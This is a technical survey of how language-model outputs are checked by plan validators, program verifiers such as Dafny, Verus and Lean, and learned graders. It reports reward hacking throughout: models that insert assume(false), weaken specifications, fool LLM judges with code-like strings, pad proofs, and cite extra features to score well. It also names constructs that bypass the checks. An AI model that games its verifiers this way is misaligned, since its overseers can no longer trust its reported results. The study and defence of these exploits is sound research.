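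When people write the planning model and a language model writes the plan, VAL checks the plan exactly against that planning model, so a plan cannot pass by looking plausible. The language model can also write the planning model, often from a description in English, and leave a planner to find the plan. Passing VAL then shows only that the plan obeys rules the language model wrote. The candidate supplies part of its own evaluator, as a probabilistic program does when it calculates its own likelihood.

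### When people write the planning model

Language models were poor planners until recently. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested several generations of models on 360 new tasks from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The models could not use tools, and the validator VAL checked every plan. A second version of each task replaced all the names with random strings, so that a model could not rely on knowing what a truck or a spanner is.

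| Planner | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. The totals combine domains with very different results. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks about tightening nuts with spanners, but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

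Recognising the domains does not seem to explain much of Gemini's success. It recognised four of the eight by their structure even with random names, so memory could have helped, but after the renaming it solved seven fewer tasks in those four domains and seven fewer in the other four.

An exact validator can also serve as a training reward. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (1.7 billion parameters) on 40,000 problems from ten domains. After training on example plans, it wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from those domains. Another version trained on example plans for a shorter time, then went through a round of reinforcement learning with the verdict of the validator VAL as the reward. Its performance levelled off in about half as many passes over the data, but every version scored 0% on two domains left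 out of the training.

Nothing in this result suggests an exploit. The plans in the familiar domains were valid but poor evidence of a general ability to plan. The study tested one small model with one run per version, so it does not show that larger models would fail in the same way.

Although VAL checked plans accurately, the reward favoured doing almost nothing on harder problems. A valid plan earned 1, a plan that ran but missed the goal earned 0.1, and a plan that broke a precondition lost 0.1. A single legal but useless action therefore earned 0.1. An attempt to reach the goal that succeeds with probability p and otherwise breaks a precondition earns p − 0.1(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 0.1 only if p is above 18%. Belcamino and colleagues do not report that the model learned to submit useless plans. It could already write reasonable plans when the reinforcement learning began, which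 probably made this less likely.

### A delivery without the package

Suppose a truck and a package are both at a depot, and the goal is to have the package at a shop. The correct plan has three steps: load the package, drive to the shop, and unload. In PDDL, the last action could look like this, where `?p` is the package, `?t` the truck and `?l` the location:

```
(:action unload
  :parameters (?p ?t ?l)
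  :precondition (and (in ?p ?t) (at ?t ?l))
  :effect (and (at ?p ?l) (not (in ?p ?t))))
```

Suppose a language model writes the domain file and leaves out `(in ?p ?t)`, the precondition that the package is in the truck. The two-step plan "drive, unload" then passes. Driving puts the truck at the shop, which is all `unload` now requires, and unloading adds the fact that the package is at the shop. VAL correctly reports that the plan reaches the goal, although a real truck would arrive empty.

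The correct three-step plan passes under the faulty model too, so testing known good plans would not reveal the fault. But a search that prefers short plans will choose the faulty model over a correct one. If 5% of the models it samples have this fault and the rest are correct, a search with 20 samples returns a faulty model 64% of the time. If the score depended only on whether a plan exists, all the models would tie, and a random choice among them would be faulty 5% of the time.

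A grammar or schema would not help, because the faulty action is valid PDDL. A plan that should fail is a better test. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a language model a flawed domain file, plans that must work, and plans that must fail at a particular step. Here, the test would require "drive, unload" to fail at step two. Another test could check that the package is always in exactly one place. In the faulty model it ends up at both the depot and the shop, since only `load` removes it from the depot. Either test has to come from someone who knows how deliveries work. If the same language model writes the test, it may repeat the same error.

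Removing a precondition or a goal never makes a solvable problem unsolvable, because every plan that worked before still works. Adding a false fact to the initial state usually doesn't either. Repeatedly editing a planning model until the planner succeeds therefore favors edits that make the problem easier. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a system in which one agent adds initial facts whose absence prevents the planner from finding a solution. The agent is instructed to add only facts that the task description implies, but the planner cannot check whether it does. In the delivery problem, falsely stating that the package starts in the truck would also make "drive, unload" valid.

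### Well-formed files that describe the wrong task

Language models can write planning files that work but describe the wrong problem. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, July 2024) gave models a finished domain file and an English description of a task, and asked for the problem file. A parser could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's files, and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% described the right one. If a search had kept every solvable file, only about 26% of those files would have been correct.

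Zuo and colleagues checked whether a file was correct by comparing it with a reference file. Two files can describe the same task with different object names, or leave different parts of the goal implicit. The comparison algorithm therefore turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds the facts that must hold whenever the goal is reached, and tests whether the graphs match.

The 24.8% figure probably understates how well GPT-4o understood the tasks. The models often added object types, which two of the three domains did not use, and accuracy rose considerably when the comparison ignored them. The figure is also old for a claim about current models, but it remains influential. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites Planetarium's results as evidence that writing specifications is the main bottleneck. The review gives its lowest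 certainty rating to seven of its nine main claims.

Newer models do better on some tests. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes a system that writes PDDL and passes it to a planner. With GPT-5.4, the system solved every problem in three of the four PlanBench datasets tested and more than 90% of those in the fourth.

The gap remains, though. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) accepted a problem file only if it was well-formed, a planner solved it, VAL accepted the plan and a language model found no mismatch with the description. Files often passed all four checks without matching the reference. This also happened with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, especially on problems with durations or quantities. Some of these files may describe the task correctly in another way, so a mismatch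 is weaker evidence of an error than a failed plan.

In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026), a language model turned descriptions of scheduling tasks into PDDL. It reproduced 99% of the actions but only 10% of the dependencies between them and 1% of the goals. A planner can still solve a file with these omissions, but its plan may skip required work. Only 0.1% of the resulting plans were correct. This rose to 79.3% when the system first wrote out the structure of the task in an intermediate form and then translated that into PDDL.

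Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, tested plans without relying on a reference file. Their agent, PDDLCoder, writes both the domain file and the problem file, and can call VAL and a planner as it works. They then ran the final plan in a separate simulated environment that had the correct rules and gave the agent no feedback. A second language model, the plan reviewer, read each plan and the English description, but not the PDDL, and looked for steps that made no sense. The table gives the results for 106 problems.

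| Model | Plan worked | Plan failed in the environment | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 95 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash without the plan reviewer | 73 | 28 | 5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 | 31 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56 | 21 | 29 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 11 | 49 | 46 |

With DeepSeek, 91% of the plans that the planner found also worked in the environment, but with Qwen only 18% did. Finding a plan was therefore weak evidence that the planning model was right. A few failures may instead be translation errors, because a language model translated each plan into the environment's action names, and this step failed for about 2% of plans known to be correct.

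One of the four test domains involves moving coloured rings between pegs, and the language models often allowed the robot to take a ring from underneath another. As in the delivery example, the mistake is a missing precondition. The plan reviewer could detect it from the plan alone, and adding the reviewer raised success in this domain from 40% to 93%. The reviewer also roughly doubled the amount of text the models wrote, and success in another domain, the Tower of Hanoi, fell from 85% to 75%. Each setting had only one run, so the fall may be chance.

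### Mistakes and exploits

Nearly all of these failures look like ordinary modelling errors. In the Planetarium test, GPT-4o received no reward for writing solvable files, and no search selected among them. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) describes a domain file that uses both `tile-clear` and `tile-free` for the same fact, a mistake with no obvious advantage. If one action updates the first and another checks the second, the check can use an outdated value.

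PDDLCoder's agent could see whether the planner succeeded, so it had some incentive to make problems easier. But Laule and colleagues attribute the faulty plans to constraints that the models failed to infer. These studies provide strong evidence of modelling errors. None of them documents a search that weakened a planning model and kept it for its better score, so the delivery exploit remains a prediction about how selection would affect such errors.

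A documented exploit comes from a related setting, where an agent's actions count as the plan. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which an agent carries out requests on a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. The verifier compares every action that changes something with a reference list and checks that the actions follow the required order. Details such as the identity of an email must match exactly. A language model judges whether free text, such as the body of a message, is equivalent to the reference version.

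Froger and colleagues also trained an agent with this verifier as the reward. In the search tasks, only the final message to the user counts, so the result depends heavily on the judge. The agent learned to fill this message with strings that resembled increasingly complex code. When asked which contact appeared in the most calendar events, it sent long, nested conditions about attendees without naming anyone, and the judge accepted the answer.

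Froger and colleagues fixed this by also asking the judge about the message's style on every task. This stopped the exploit in later experiments, and they saw no further reward hacking. They do not report how often the exploit occurred. Because the judge is still a language model, a wrong answer in an ordinary style might get through.

The benchmark also shows that a verifier can be more precise when its language model has less to judge. On 450 human-labelled runs, a language model judging whole runs by itself had a precision of 0.53, so almost half of the runs it accepted were failures. The full verifier used the same model only for free text and had a precision of 0.99. An agent trained against the verifier may still find errors in it that these benchmark runs rarely trigger.

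*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a similar risk. Part of its reward comes from a judge that looks for repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, and an agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times. The system therefore adds exact checks for repeated and useless commands. These checks can only lower the reward, so an agent cannot gain points by passing them.

Checking actions one at a time can also leave the whole plan unsafe. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents carrying out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes.

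### Returning a counterexample

A search can also check whether a program has a particular property and return an example where it fails. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, used this to generate heuristics, functions that estimate how far a state is from the goal. Hill climbing, a simple search method, always moves to a neighbouring state with a lower estimate and gets stuck if there is none. They require that hill climbing never gets stuck, whichever improving moves it takes. A checker follows these moves from the initial state. If it finds a state with no improving move, it stops and gives the language model that state, its estimate and the estimates of all the neighbouring states.

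In one example, there are two stacks of two blocks, and the goal is to swap the upper blocks. The first heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, which gave an estimate of 4. Picking up either block raised the estimate to 5, because the heuristic added a penalty of 2 for the other block being in the way only after the first was picked up, so hill climbing was stuck at the start. The repaired heuristic accounted for the obstruction from the start. The initial estimate became 6, and picking up a block lowered it to 5.

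The method needed an average of 3.4 programs per domain, compared with 25 for an earlier method that generates a fixed number of programs and keeps the best. Evaluation took about 11 minutes per domain instead of 206 hours of processor time, partly because the checker stops at the first failure. On 900 larger test tasks, the heuristics solved an average of 623 by hill climbing alone, while the earlier method solved 573 with a more thorough search. When Pereira and colleagues kept the repair loop but reported only which task had failed and how much searching it had taken, the heuristics solved 412 by hill climbing, so the counterexamples seem to account for much of the improvement.

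A misleading heuristic can prevent the planner from finding a plan, but it cannot make an invalid plan pass, because people wrote the planning model and the planner takes only legal actions. This assumes that the heuristics, which are unrestricted Python, do not modify the planner's code.

The checker spends at most 30 seconds on each training task and passes a heuristic if it finds no counterexample in that time. A slow enough heuristic could therefore pass without having the property, though Pereira and colleagues do not report any that did. In 2,700 test runs, hill climbing got stuck only once, but about 830 runs reached the time limit and might have got stuck if they had continued.

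### Programs that solve every instance

A proof can cover all the tasks in a domain, including those nobody has tested. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6-Sol to write a program that produces a plan for any task in a domain, and then to prove in Lean that every plan it produces can be executed and reaches the goal. In the spanner domain, for example, the program has the man pick up every spanner on his way to the gate and use a different one for each loose nut.

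The method succeeded in 12 of 13 domains, taking 9 to 54 minutes for each. The researchers helped the language model by supplying a strategy from earlier work, which they corrected where necessary. In the remaining domain, the program solved all the easy and medium competition tasks, but the language model could not prove that the program always works.

Language models sometimes get Lean code accepted without proving the intended statement, so Stein and colleagues added four checks. They reject code that changes how Lean reads later code, require the theorem to appear exactly as they wrote it, allow only Lean's standard axioms, and recheck the complete proof from scratch. They do not report whether the language model tried anything these checks would reject. An ordinary program, not a language model, translates the PDDL into Lean.

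The proof covers only tasks that satisfy constraints written by people. In the spanner tasks, one constraint is that there must be at least as many spanners as nuts, because otherwise some tasks would have no solution. If the constraints contradicted each other, no task would satisfy them and any program would count as complete. The language model cannot introduce such a contradiction here because it does not write the constraints.

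Any mistake in the domain file also carries over to the proof. With the precondition missing from `unload`, Lean could accept a proof that driving to the shop and unloading delivers every package.

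## Verified programs with empty specifications

A Lean proof that every package gets delivered is worth little if the planning model lets an empty truck deliver one. Verified software has the same weakness. A verified program comes with a specification of what it must do and a proof that it meets the specification for every permitted input, not just the tested ones. If a language model writes the specification as well as the program and the proof, a search can succeed by making the specification easy to meet.

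### How a verifier checks a program

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for the language Rust. In both, a function's specification has two parts. The `requires` clause, or precondition, defines which inputs the function must handle. The `ensures` clause, or postcondition, defines what must be true of the result. The programmer also adds hints for the proof, such as loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a loop repeats.

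Suppose a function adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, where n is at least 0. It starts with s = 0 and i = 0. While i is less than n, it increases i by 1 and then adds i to s. The postcondition is s = n(n + 1)/2, and the invariants are s = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists what Dafny must prove about such a loop:

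- The invariants hold at the start. Here both sides of the equation are 0.
- Each repetition preserves them. Here i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2.
- They imply the postcondition when the loop ends. At that point i is no longer less than n, so i = n.

Dafny and Verus turn these claims into logical formulas and pass them to an automatic solver. The verifier rejects the program unless the solver proves all of them.

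Lean treats a statement as a type, like "number" or "string", and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. As Stein and colleagues explain, commands called tactics build this object, and a small program called the kernel checks that the finished object has the right type. The check is the same whether a person or a language model chose the tactics.

Of the methods in these cases, verification restricts output most strictly. A grammar accepts any program with the right form, and a test suite accepts any program that works on the tested inputs. A verifier rejects a program that could violate its specification on even one permitted input. It also rejects many correct programs because their proofs are incomplete.

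### Sorting by returning an empty list

Suppose a function must sort a list of numbers, and its only postcondition is that the output is in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list passes with a valid and very short proof, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The table shows how stronger postconditions rule out wrong answers for the input [3, 1, 1].

| Postcondition | Wrong output that still passes |
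|---|---|
| The output is sorted | [] |
| It is also as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| It also contains the same distinct values | [1, 3, 3] |
| The output is sorted and is a rearrangement of the input | None |

A rearrangement contains every number exactly as often as the input does, so only [1, 1, 3] passes the last version. This version is also harder to prove, because the model has to show that no sorting step loses or duplicates a number. If the score depends only on whether the verifier accepts the program, a model that can choose the postcondition does better by choosing a weak one.

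Even with a complete postcondition, a useless program can pass verification. If a sorting function's precondition requires the input to be sorted already, the function can return it unchanged. If no input can meet the precondition, any function passes. A function that runs forever never returns a wrong result, so it also passes unless the verifier requires it to finish.

The model can also make the verifier accept a statement without proof. In Verus, `assume(false)` adds a false statement to the known facts. Anything follows from a falsehood, so the verifier then accepts whatever the function is supposed to guarantee. Programmers use this for debugging, to skip one part of a proof while they work on another. Dafny has `{:axiom}`, which lets a programmer declare a statement true without proof, and `{:verify false}`, which turns off checking for part of a program. In Lean, `sorry` stands in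 for an unfinished step. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) uses `sorry` and `assume(false)` as placeholders for the code that the model has to write, so a Verus task can pass the verifier before the model has written anything.

### AlphaVerus

In *AlphaVerus*, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) describe a search that found several of these shortcuts. They wanted a language model to write Rust verified with Verus, but fewer than ten public code repositories used Verus, so the model had few examples to learn from. They had Llama 3.1 70B translate 562 Dafny programs, including their specifications, into Verus. They used accepted translations as examples in later prompts and did not change the model's weights.

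The model wrote 256 translations of each program. If Verus accepted none of them, a tree search called Treefinement tried to repair those with valid syntax. The model received a program with the verifier's error messages and wrote new versions, and the search gave more attempts to versions with higher scores. The score was

s = (v − 0.1e − 0.03w) / (v + u),

where v is the number of verified functions, u the number of unverified ones, e the number of errors and w the number of warnings. A program with two verified functions, one unverified function and one error scores (2 − 0.1)/3 = 0.63.

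This score measures how close a program is to acceptance, regardless of what its functions do. Adding seven trivial functions to the example would raise its score to (9 − 0.1)/10 = 0.89 without repairing anything. Aggarwal and colleagues do not report that the model did this. Putting `assume(false)` in the unverified function is more direct, because it makes Verus accept the program and ends the search.

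Aggarwal and colleagues ran the system on 100 programs without its usual filters. At first, only one accepted translation contained `assume(false)`. After that translation became an example for later prompts, the model soon used the line in every program. The number of accepted translations rose, but the number of correct ones levelled off. When the researchers blocked such debugging statements, the model produced trivial specifications and used a rarer setting that allows infinite loops.

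The full system has three filters. One is a list of rules that rejects `assume(false)`, trivial preconditions and a marker that exempts code from verification. In another, a language model compares the translated specification with the original several times, and the system discards the translation if enough of the verdicts are negative. In the last, a language model receives only the specification and tries to write a trivial program that meets it, such as one that returns an empty array. If Verus accepts any of 32 attempts, the system discards the translation because its specification is too weak. The system collected 579 such exploits and kept 247 translations.

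The exploit filter would probably catch a sorting specification that allows [] or [0, 0, 0]. It would probably miss the one that allows [1, 3, 3], since it is hard to meet that specification for every input without sorting the list.

Comparing specifications is difficult because some changes are legitimate. Computer integers have a maximum size, so a Verus translation may need a limit on the input that the Dafny original did not need. The comparison prompt gives the example of calculating Fibonacci numbers, where n ≤ 47 is a reasonable limit but n ≤ 5 is not.

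One of the translations in the paper's appendix has the wrong specification. The Dafny program defines a sequence that starts at 0. At step n, it subtracts n from the previous value if that value is greater than n, and otherwise adds n. The Verus translation instead specifies n(n + 1)/2. Both give 0, 1, 3 and 6 for n from 0 to 3, but at n = 4 the original gives 2 and the translation gives 10. The proof is valid because the translated program calculates n(n + 1)/2.

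In the final test, people wrote the specifications, so the model could not weaken them. It had 256 attempts to write each program and its proof.

| Method | HumanEval tasks solved | MBPP tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.8% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 27.1% | 35.9% |
| Llama with AlphaVerus's examples | 27.1% | 59.1% |
| The same, with repair in a straight line | 29.4% | 62.8% |
| The same, with tree search | 32.9% | 65.7% |

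Most of the improvement came from the collected examples. On the 85 HumanEval tasks, tree search solved only three more than straight-line repair. The table does not show how much the filters contributed, and the experiment without them removed all three filters at once.

### How common weak specifications are

Later studies report very different rates of empty specifications, partly because the models' instructions differed. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on programming tasks in Dafny, using a prompt from an earlier study. Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs for HumanEval. Of those accepted, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification.

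I would not count these as exploits, because the example in the prompt had no postcondition either. 92.6% of the programs also passed HumanEval's standard tests. But for most of them, the verifier had shown little more than that the code was well formed and would finish running, so "99.1% verified" does not mean "99.1% proved correct".

In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four systems that had to write a specification for each function, using five language models and 762 tasks. They examined 7,081 results that Verus had accepted and found that only 104 (1.5%) had a precondition that no input could meet or a postcondition that every output met.

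Weak specifications were more common than empty ones. One function had to return a shortest list from a collection. Its specification required the right length but did not require the result to come from the collection, so for [1, 2] and [3] it allowed the answer [9]. Overall, example inputs and outputs exposed a problem in 23.6% of the accepted results, and Verus could prove only 46.8% equivalent to a reference specification. Some of the rest may still be correct, since the solver may have failed to find a proof or the reference may be wrong.

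It is less clear whether selecting for acceptance makes specifications emptier. With GPT-4o, AutoVerus had more results accepted than StarVerus (77.0% against 73.4%), but 12.6% of its postconditions were always true, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus. Choosing between them by acceptance rate would therefore select the system with more empty specifications. Across all the systems, however, always-true postconditions were rarer among accepted results (1.4%) than among those whose proofs failed (4.6%), perhaps because poor attempts had both problems. Each system produced only one final result per task, so a long search could behave differently.

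Published benchmarks have weak specifications too. Wang, Jiang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious reference specifications, and reviewers found probable defects in 36. Six of these were vacuous, and 20 lacked a guarantee. *A benchmark for vericoding* includes a specification for convolution, a way of combining two lists. It requires only that the result have the right length, so a function that returns the right number of zeros would pass.

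Generated specifications can help find such defects. One reference specification for the minimum of an array did not require the minimum to be an element of the array, but all 11 accepted specifications, from five language models, did. After Wang, Jiang and colleagues added this requirement to the reference, they could prove ten of the 11 equivalent to it.

### Bans, proof checkers and the missing requirement

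A list of banned constructs can catch `{:axiom}`, `{:verify false}` and `sorry`, but a ban on the exact text `assume(false)` would miss `assume(1 > 2)`, which has the same effect. Banning every assumption is safer, and a finished proof should rarely need one. The exception is code that calls unverified libraries, for which people can write and review the necessary assumptions in advance.

An independent proof checker checks the proof itself instead of looking for suspicious text. In Lean, the evaluator can keep its own copy of the theorem, check the finished proof against it with the kernel, and list every axiom the proof uses. Lean records `sorry` as an axiom, so an unfinished step appears in the list even if the model hid it in another lemma. Dafny and Verus normally rely on their solvers and do not produce a separate proof for a small kernel to check, so the list of banned constructs matters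 more for them.

Neither method would reject the sorting function that returns an empty list. Its proof needs no assumptions or extra axioms, and an independent checker would correctly confirm it. Both methods compare the program with the written specification, which does not require the output to keep the input's numbers.

Vempaty and colleagues screen for empty specifications by rejecting any Dafny function in which no postcondition mentions something defined in a separate specification file. The check takes less than 10 milliseconds, but it can reject a good postcondition written directly in the function, and it accepts a reference to a useless definition. In one of their examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the definition only requires a result of at least 0, so the function passes even though it returns 0 for [5, 3, 7].

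Their own system enforces this check on every program it counts as fully verified. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of those programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, although errors in translating Dafny to Rust or in the tests could explain some failures. On the harder set, only 1,545 of 6,870 attempts (22%) were fully verified.

The most direct protection is for people to write the specification and prevent the model from changing it, as with the GPU kernels in Kuiper. If the model has to write the specification, the evaluator needs a separate test of it. *Re:Form* (2025) describes training with an extra reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference specification, but this requires one for every training task.

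An easier test is to give the specification wrong outputs and see whether it rejects them. For the input [3, 1, 1], a sorting specification should reject [], [0, 0, 0] and [1, 3, 3]. Wang, Jiang and colleagues deliberately weakened 415 postconditions, and the wrong outputs in their test sets exposed 334 of them (80%). Such a test works only for the mistakes that a person or program included in it.

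### Proofs graded by a language model

Most mathematical proofs are written in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. A language model can grade them against the original problem, so nobody has to write a formal specification. But a learned grader sometimes accepts invalid proofs, and training can make these more common. The same problem arises with graders that check only answers. In an experiment in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a fine-tuned grader's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's judgments after about 450 training steps, while a rule-based grader's rewards stayed close to those judgments.

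*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company MiniMax, describes the company's proof-writing system. The system scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly the gold-medal threshold. The paper also describes how an earlier model had learned to exploit its grader, a single language model with a marking scheme.

During that training, the share of proofs that the grader scored highly but an independent scorer rated poorly rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. The average proof grew from 3,500 to 10,000 characters. Numbered steps and sections headed "Verification" became standard, and the share of proofs that began with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%. At difficult points, the model sometimes wrote "it can be shown" instead of giving the argument. None of these habits makes a proof wrong, but together they made weak proofs look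 more like exemplary solutions.

For the next model, MiniMax built a grader with four layers. Simple rules give zero to malformed or overlong answers. A language model then rewrites each remaining proof in a standard format, so that style affects the score less. Three graders, using two different language models, score the result, some with a marking scheme and some without. The final reward is the lowest of the three scores.

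If three graders made independent errors, and each accepted 10% of wrong proofs and 90% of correct ones, all three would accept only 0.1% of the wrong proofs and 73% of the correct ones. MiniMax chose to lose some correct proofs in this way, and the extra grading also slowed training noticeably. It reports no comparable error rate for the new grader, so the contest score is only indirect evidence that the repair worked.

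Real graders often make the same mistakes as each other. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) tested versions of the language model Nemotron as graders on 300 proofs. When a proof needed eight favourable judgments from one version, eight wrong proofs were accepted. Requiring eight more from a second version reduced that to two, but using a third version instead of the second reduced it only to six. The choice of second grader therefore mattered a lot, though the numbers are small.

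That paper's search accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments from the two better-matched versions are favourable. Accepting 14 out of 16 would have raised the share of wrong proofs accepted from about 1% to 17%. Strictness makes sense because a wrong acceptance ends the search, while a wrongly rejected proof stays available for further work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a search that stops when a proof passes 64 checks, but the same model writes the proofs and performs all the checks, so an error it consistently misses would pass all 64.

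MaxProof also takes precautions during the search. It starts with 32 proofs, grades each four times and stops early only when at least two have perfect grades. The grader's instructions tell it to separate what the proof contains from what the grader worked out for itself, because a grader that fills in a missing step may give the proof credit for it. MiniMax reports that this was among the most useful changes.

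AlphaVerus's comparison filter is also a learned grader, but its task is narrower because Verus checks the proof and the language model only compares two specifications. The filter could use the same precautions, such as using different language models and requiring a unanimous verdict. The translation that specified n(n + 1)/2 would still be hard to judge if every grader checked only the first few values.

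## Access-policy explanations scored by deliberately weakened verifiers

When a language model grades proofs, its error rate is hard to measure without a better grader. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (November 2026) uses a task small enough for a computer to work out the correct score for every answer. A model has to explain why an access policy allows or blocks a request. The researchers weakened the scoring in seven ways and trained models on each weakened version, while also recording the correct scores.

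### Computing the true reasons

The requests come from AI agents trying to use a tool, for example to send an email. An access policy is an ordered list of rules, and the first rule that matches a request determines the outcome. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) lists the nine rules of one such policy, GlassGate. One blocks the tool `payments.transfer` unless the session has elevated authentication.

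Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the level of authentication. Each feature has two to twelve possible values, so there are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a computer to store the decision for every one.

A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values determines the decision, whatever values the other features take. Suppose the policy blocks a transfer by an intern with basic authentication. The tool and the authentication level are sufficient, because the policy blocks every transfer made with basic authentication. The tool alone is not sufficient, because a transfer with elevated authentication could go through. Adding the user's role keeps the set sufficient, but the role is unnecessary. A minimal reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed, and one decision can have several minimal reasons.

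The exact reward is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), F1 = 2PR/(P + R), with deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Precision is the share of an explanation's cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. Recall is the share of a minimal reason's features that the explanation cites, calculated for the minimal reason that gives the highest share.

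In one explanation from the study, the model cited eight features, but only three of them mattered. Precision is 3/8 = 0.375, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.75/1.375 = 0.545. A verifier that checks only for sufficiency gives this explanation the maximum score, because fixing all eight features also fixes the three that matter.

### Selection error

Selection error is the chance that a verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two answers, with a tie counting as half an error. Take four explanations of the same decision:

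| Explanation cites | Exact reward | Sufficiency check | Check of the decision only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three features that matter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two of the three | 0.8 | Below 1 | 1 |
| Eight features, including the three | 0.545 | 1 | 1 |
| Only irrelevant features | 0 | Normally lowest | 1 |

These make six pairs. The sufficiency check gives the best explanation and the padded one the same score, and it ranks the padded one above the explanation with two features. Counting a tie as half an error, its selection error is 1.5/6, or 25%. The decision check ties every pair, so its selection error is 50%, the same as choosing at random.

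The researchers did this for 60 requests, using sentence templates to write six kinds of explanation whose cited features they knew in advance. The selection error was 0.504 for the outcome-only verifier, which checks just the decision, and 0.208 for the sufficiency check. This audit can be run without the model that will later be trained.

They also recorded whether each verifier scored explanations too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). The table gives the results of a second audit, on the policies used in training, and the exact reward that each model earned after training. Where the last column has two numbers, they come from two separate runs.

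| Verifier | Difference from the exact reward | Selection error | Average bias | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Checks only the decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Does not penalise extra features | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Leaves out precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature's cited status with this probability | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
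| Noise, 15% | As above | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | As above | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Treats related features as one | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale policy | Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | A language model decides which features the text cites | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

A verifier can get many decisions wrong and still rank answers well. Deleting one rule from GlassGate changed 10% of decisions, but the resulting verifier's selection error was only 0.042.

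### Four outcomes of training

The model, Qwen3-4B, was first trained on example explanations. Before reinforcement learning, its true quality was 0.731 on 96 requests from policies it never trained on. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning with the exact reward, it reached a mean of 0.871.

With the sufficiency check as the reward, the model learned to cite extra features, which the check ignores. In one run, the check's score reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667, and the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5. In another run, that average rose from 5.1 to 8.6. The explanations did not get longer, so monitoring their length would not have detected the exploit. The recall-only verifier, which also ignores extra features, had the same effect.

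The model learned almost nothing from the outcome-only verifier. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight explanations in a group usually got the same reward. The training algorithm subtracted the group's mean from each reward, which left no signal in 137 of the 150 steps.

Noise weakened the learning signal without giving the model anything to exploit. A 15% chance of misreading each of ten features means that 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%, of explanations have at least one feature misread. In an earlier version of the training, which did not limit the size of each update, the same noise made quality collapse to 0.083.

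The stale policy, the coarse categories and the language-model judge did little or no harm. The stale verifier's scores were far too low, but subtracting the group's mean removes an error that affects all answers equally, so it is mostly the ranking that matters.

The researchers conclude that optimistic verifiers are more dangerous than pessimistic ones. They model quality loss as the selection error times the share of steps with a usable signal times a constant, which is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. The recall-only verifier and 15% noise are useful to compare because their selection errors are almost equal (0.193 and 0.192). Quality fell by 0.179 with the recall-only verifier and by 0.193 with noise in the first run, but the recall-only verifier had a usable signal in only half the steps.

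So optimism did more harm per update, but the noise did just as much in total. I therefore wouldn't take the result to mean that a noisy verifier is acceptable as long as it errs on the strict side. The researchers also fitted the formula after these runs, and it predicts less than half of the loss under the outcome-only verifier.

### What replicated

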